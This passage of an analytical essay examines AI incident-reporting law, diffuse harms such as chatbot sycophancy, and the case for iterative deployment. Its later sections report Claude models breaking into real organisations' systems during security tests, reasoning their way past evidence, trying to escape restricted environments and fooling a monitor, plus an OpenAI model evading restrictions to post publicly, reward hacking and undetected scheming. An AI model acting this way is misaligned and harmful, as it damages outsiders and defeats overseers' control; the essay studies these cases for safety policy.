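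SB 53 would probably produce no reports of the 150 deaths. The AI Act's definition could produce up to 150 separate reports, if the chatbot fell under the reporting duty and its provider could link it to each death. A rule like DORA's would produce one report covering all 150 deaths, which is the most useful of the three outcomes because it would direct attention to the common cause.

DORA's thresholds would need adjusting for a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users. A threshold of 100,000 people is about one user in 12,000, so almost any fault would count as major. Root causes are also easier to establish in banking. Engineers can usually trace two failed payments to the same broken server, but two suicides after conversations with the same chatbot may have very different causes.

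*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents for assuming that one AI system causes each incident in one occurrence. One of its examples is the Chinese-linked espionage, in which the hackers split their attack into small tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. No single task was clearly reportable under the draft. Another is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and made each driver pay a little more, although no company had arranged it and no single system was at fault.

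### Harms with no beginning or end

A rule for grouping incidents only works if there are incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing, low-level harm across a population, with no single incident that marks its start or end. Their examples include psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual decline of reliable information. As evidence of scale, they cite OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show signs of a mental health crisis. That estimate has no comparison group, so it doesn't establish how large the standing condition is.

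Event-based reporting rules work badly for diffuse, continuous harm. If any harm triggers a report, the rule is triggered constantly and people soon ignore it, but if only a distinct event does, the harm never leads to a report.

Gomez and colleagues propose to borrow a solution from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every week, so they don't raise an alarm over each stolen card. They compare their losses with a baseline and respond when these exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. This would take three steps:

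1. Companies and regulators agree on categories. At present OpenAI measures signs of psychosis and mania while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so nobody can combine their figures.
2. Companies measure these categories continuously instead of publishing an occasional study.
3. Someone sets the limits that trigger a report, such as a sudden spike or a sustained rise.

The huge number of users would make changes easier to detect. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania came to about 560,000 people a week. If users' troubles were independent, chance alone would move that number by only about 750 from week to week (the square root of 560,000), so an increase of 1 per cent, or 5,600 people, would stand out. A sudden jump after an update would be a strong reason to examine the update, especially if the company had released it to some users before others. A slow rise would be harder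 to interpret, because the company might have attracted different users or changed how it detects a crisis.

A more serious weakness of the proposal is that a constant harm shows no abnormal change. If a chatbot had contributed to 1,000 deaths a year ever since its release, those deaths would be part of the baseline, and a monitor that looked only for changes would miss them. Gomez and colleagues also allow for limits on the level of a harm, which would catch this case. But then somebody has to decide how much of the harm is tolerable, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does for factories, and compare the harm with what people would have suffered without the chatbot.

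Gomez and colleagues point out that AI companies hold nearly all the relevant data and have the least incentive to report it. Without common rules, each company will in effect set its own baseline for what counts as normal. Gomez and colleagues also think a harm should count as more severe when it affects vulnerable people. Companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but no one uses these estimates when rating an incident.

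### An alarm or a count

There are good reasons to keep definitions narrow. A company can work out fairly quickly whether more than 50 people died in one incident, and a court can check its answer, but people would argue for years over what counts as "significant psychological harm to users". A broad duty to report could also make the worst cases harder to find. If companies had to report every user who showed signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI alone would have filed more than half a million reports a week in late 2025, and an official looking for a report of a stolen model or a planned attack would have had to search through them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high bar, saying that it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. Legislatures can likewise leave those harms to consumer protection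 law and the courts.

These arguments are convincing reasons for reserving alarms for rare, serious events, but much weaker reasons for not counting diffuse harms at all. Health authorities require immediate notification of a single case of smallpox and track ordinary influenza through regular statistics. Similarly, a company could send a regulator one page of figures every three months without diverting attention from an emergency such as a cyberattack.

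Lawsuits over diffuse harm don't fill the gap either. To sue, a person must know that something went wrong and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. A user who has become slightly lonelier meets neither condition, and 150 families in different states may never learn of one another.

The California legislature gave a broad purpose for SB 53, finding that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That summary could list few incidents even in a year when chatbots contributed to 150 scattered deaths. The law also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of frontier models and developers are out of date, but the review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

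## Whether small early failures make release a safe way to learn

Rules that leave most diffuse harm uncounted weaken the case for releasing AI systems early, because developers can't correct failures that nobody notices. Set out in full, the case has five premises:

1. Early failures are small in each case.
2. So their total is tolerable.
3. People can undo what the failures do.
4. Developers notice and correct them.
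5. What developers learn carries over to failures that nobody could undo.

If all five are true, early release is a safe way to learn how to build later systems.

OpenAI has come closest to making the whole argument. If AI develops gradually, OpenAI says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it recommended deploying less powerful versions of AI to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, Altman said that the company would "have to deploy even more iteratively" as its models became more capable, though it was not yet obvious how.

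Critics mostly dispute the last premise. MIRI rejects it outright and wants developers to wait until they know how to avoid extinction. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's statement strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagrees with several of them.

Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accepts the argument for misuse but rejects it for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Its author expects people to misuse a model on a small scale before anyone does so on a large scale, so the developer will probably notice in time to withdraw it. But the author doubts that behavioural tests can provide strong evidence against scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. If it did so once in ten million tasks, a developer that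 tested it on 100,000 tasks would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen.

### What the first three premises need

Premise 1 is true for most users and probably false for a few. It also has to hold for each person's total use of a system, since a minute lost in every conversation can add up to months.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Someone who accepts full aggregation has to estimate the total harm and show that the benefits outweigh it. Under limited aggregation, a developer may ignore trivial losses only when they must be weighed against a much graver harm, so the view doesn't excuse flattery that the company could easily remove. If the system also kills a few people, someone defending the release probably has to apply the ex ante test too, and show that the risk was worth taking for vulnerable users as well as for the average user.

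Premise 3 holds only if the people harmed recover, and the company can't ensure that by withdrawing the model. Most of the effects researchers have measured in adults seem to fade, but deaths are permanent, and there is little evidence about children.

Even if we grant all this, early release is only better than waiting if developers find dangerous faults in time. Smaller failures are easier to tolerate, but they are also easier to miss.

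### Sycophancy after April 2025

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which is good evidence for premise 4. The company also worked out why it had missed the fault. It explained that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that it had not built its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, into its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

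OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions and users seemed happy. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try models before release, and publish the known limitations of its updates. The programmer Willison (2025), who had found the company's first statement thin, compared this fuller account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

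It is harder to tell whether sycophancy has declined since then. One older kind of test checks for sycophancy in a single short exchange. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) applied such tests to recent models, 22 of the 24 rates were zero, which the paper attributes to the tests having become too easy for these models.

Tests with one question can miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies, often pressing for a preferred answer. In one example, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. Eight models from 2026 failed between 26 and 64 per cent of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27 per cent. In 94 per cent of failures, the sycophancy that the judge cited came after the first reply.

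These figures are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also built each scenario in two versions, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one version, they kept that one. They tested no model from 2025, so their results don't show whether the problem has shrunk.

Comparisons over time suggest little steady progress:

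- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48, which was not significantly different from where it began.
- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend.
- Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 5.5 found a small improvement, from 1.77 to 1.60 on a ten-point scale, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

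OpenAI has reported fewer faulty replies in conversations about mental health crises and emotional reliance, which could be true even if everyday flattery has hardly changed. But the newer models still give in to social pressure on some serious matters. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) describes a test on dementia care in which a good reply had to meet seven criteria, such as mentioning the risks of deceiving a patient. GPT-5 met all seven without social pressure and an average of four when the pressure was greatest. Mistral Large's average fell from 6.0 to 0.2.

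### Why the flattery persists

Developers already know a way to reduce sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models different standing instructions and also scored how well the models acknowledged users' feelings. In this table, a "cold" reply ignored or misrepresented those feelings, or overrode the user's choices.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
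|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 2% |

The researchers wrote the last set of instructions to do well on their own test, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, a few paragraphs removed more than half of the sycophancy in both models without making them colder. If developers leave that much sycophancy in place, ignorance is probably not the main reason.

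Users' tastes may be a better explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a model that took their side to one that criticised them, which suggests that companies profit from flattery. But when Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with a version they had made more sycophantic, participants found the second less useful and enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

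These results fit together if users like roughly as much flattery as they now get. A company that flatters users much more than that will annoy them, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and they will complain. But complaints won't push it to flatter them less than it does now. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for flattery beyond what users enjoy, but only weakly supported for flattery they do enjoy, which is the kind most likely to persist for years.

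### Do small harms teach better or worse than accidents?

One advantage of diffuse failures is that they are numerous enough for even a small change after a repair to stand out from chance, as with OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in crisis. Accidents are too rare for this. Suppose a company has four accidents one year and two the next. If it should still expect four a year, it would have two or fewer about 24 per cent of the time, so the fall would be weak evidence of improvement.

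But counting faulty replies doesn't measure how much harm they do. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was much more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from their first leanings, so they ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to it. The likely reason is that even a one-sided conversation contained useful information.

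Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A developer who relied on expert opinion, or only counted flattering replies, would have drawn the wrong lesson about these decisions. The result may not apply to a quarrel with a spouse or a belief in a conspiracy, where the user is often the model's only source about what happened.

Accidents are easier to investigate than diffuse harms. An engineer can go back through the record of an accident, change one detail and run the model again from that point. If someone loses friends over a year of using a chatbot, nobody can rerun that year without the chatbot to find out whether she would have kept them.

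The security incidents of 2026 were not obvious when they happened. One of them happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A first search of about 141,000 records missed it because the company had overlooked some of the tests in which its models could reach the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and had an AI review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. By contrast, OpenAI recognised the April flattery within two or three days, because hundreds of millions of people were reading it. How quickly a developer notices a failure depends heavily on who can see it, and a diffuse failure that users dislike may be among the easiest to spot.

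### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. The company was testing how well the models could break into computers, so it asked them to attack a practice target and switched off the usual safeguards. It told them they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

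The known harm was limited. One model copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted some records. Another published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The library removed the software in less than an hour, but the model had gained access to a security company's database. The harm Anthropic describes falls far short of the 50 deaths or billion-dollar losses that laws use to define a catastrophe. But the victims were outsiders who had no say in the tests, so the company can't defend the risk as a fair exchange for benefits to them.

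In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had attacked real systems after mistaking them for part of the exercise, but by September it had changed its view. Its researchers reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

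Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

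The investigation also found a questionable training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of getting round the obstacle, and one without. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and its slightly worse results on safety tests were within the normal range of variation, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. As OpenAI had done with its sycophantic update, Anthropic gave people's preference for a model more weight than a faint warning sign.

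### How bad a failure was, and what it shows

Anthropic calls the incidents both serious and "valuable warning shots". Both descriptions can be right, because the damage a failure does is separate from the evidence it provides about later failures. Slovic and colleagues made a similar point about reactor accidents that kill nobody.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its models will attack outsiders whenever a task seems to require it, and that an incident is 50 times as likely if they have this tendency. After one incident, the company should raise its estimate to

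(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

If a stronger model with the same tendency would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss has risen by about $3.3 billion, even though the incident itself might have cost its victims only $1 million. These figures are invented, but the gap can easily be this large, because the damage depends partly on how powerful the model is and how quickly somebody stops it.

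How much damage an early failure does also depends on luck. In one of the incidents, an unreleased research model identified the system it was attacking as real and stopped at once. When the researchers reran the case, the model continued its attack most of the time. Someone who judged the model only by the damage it did in the original incident would have thought it much safer than it was.

The opposite mistake is to treat an alarming failure as if it had already done great harm, or soon would in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. It also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

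The same distinction applies to sycophancy. An update could waste a minute of everyone's time, which may be a large total harm, without the developer learning anything about catastrophe. But the April flattery may have been more informative. It arose partly because training rewarded users' approval, and the model learned to win approval at the expense of good advice. In a related problem, reward hacking, a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to get past the limits set for them.

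An experiment gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a model that researchers had trained to hack its rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Flattery and break-ins could therefore be mild and severe results of the same weakness in training. None of these experiments tested whether a more sycophantic model is also more reckless, so the connection is only plausible.

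### Do the lessons carry over?

There is some evidence for premise 5. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In another test, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also retrained a partly finished version of Mythos 5 with more of the exercises on respecting limits. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished model.

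Learning from failures may not have produced the improvement in the newer models. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, and it regards the decline in such reasoning as a side effect of other changes in training. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the tests, so the results are an uncertain guide to what the models would do in a real system.

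Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults, including a model that called price-fixing unethical in a business exercise, then justified it and fixed prices anyway. The company knew about the tendency, but says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

A lesson may also fail to carry over because a stronger model behaves differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one task for a very long time. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction. This one kept trying, and after an hour it got around its restrictions and posted a result on a public website, though its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. The earlier models had a good record because they gave up easily,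 so the company could learn little from that record about how a more persistent model would behave.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of checking each action separately. It then restored limited access and concluded that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is a fair conclusion about limited trials, but the company learned from a small group of its own staff under close monitoring and did not need a public release to do so. OpenAI also uses the term for giving models to a billion people, a policy that is much harder to defend than trying them on a few people first.

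Repairs can also stop working as models improve. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads records of what Claude has done, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic can correct that weakness now that it knows about it, but it expects that more capable models may learn to evade monitors or behave better when they recognise a test. A developer might then see fewer failures while the danger grew.

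The potential harm from a repeated failure is also growing. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability and the recklessness of Mythos 5 could do far more damage before anyone stopped it. Premise 5 is therefore most credible for the next, slightly stronger model, when the cause of a failure is known and developers can test the repair safely. It is least credible for a model that can hide its faults, and mistakes with such a model would also be the hardest to undo.

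OpenAI itself has begun to ask for more evidence in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because it thinks AI models are still too unpredictable for arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.
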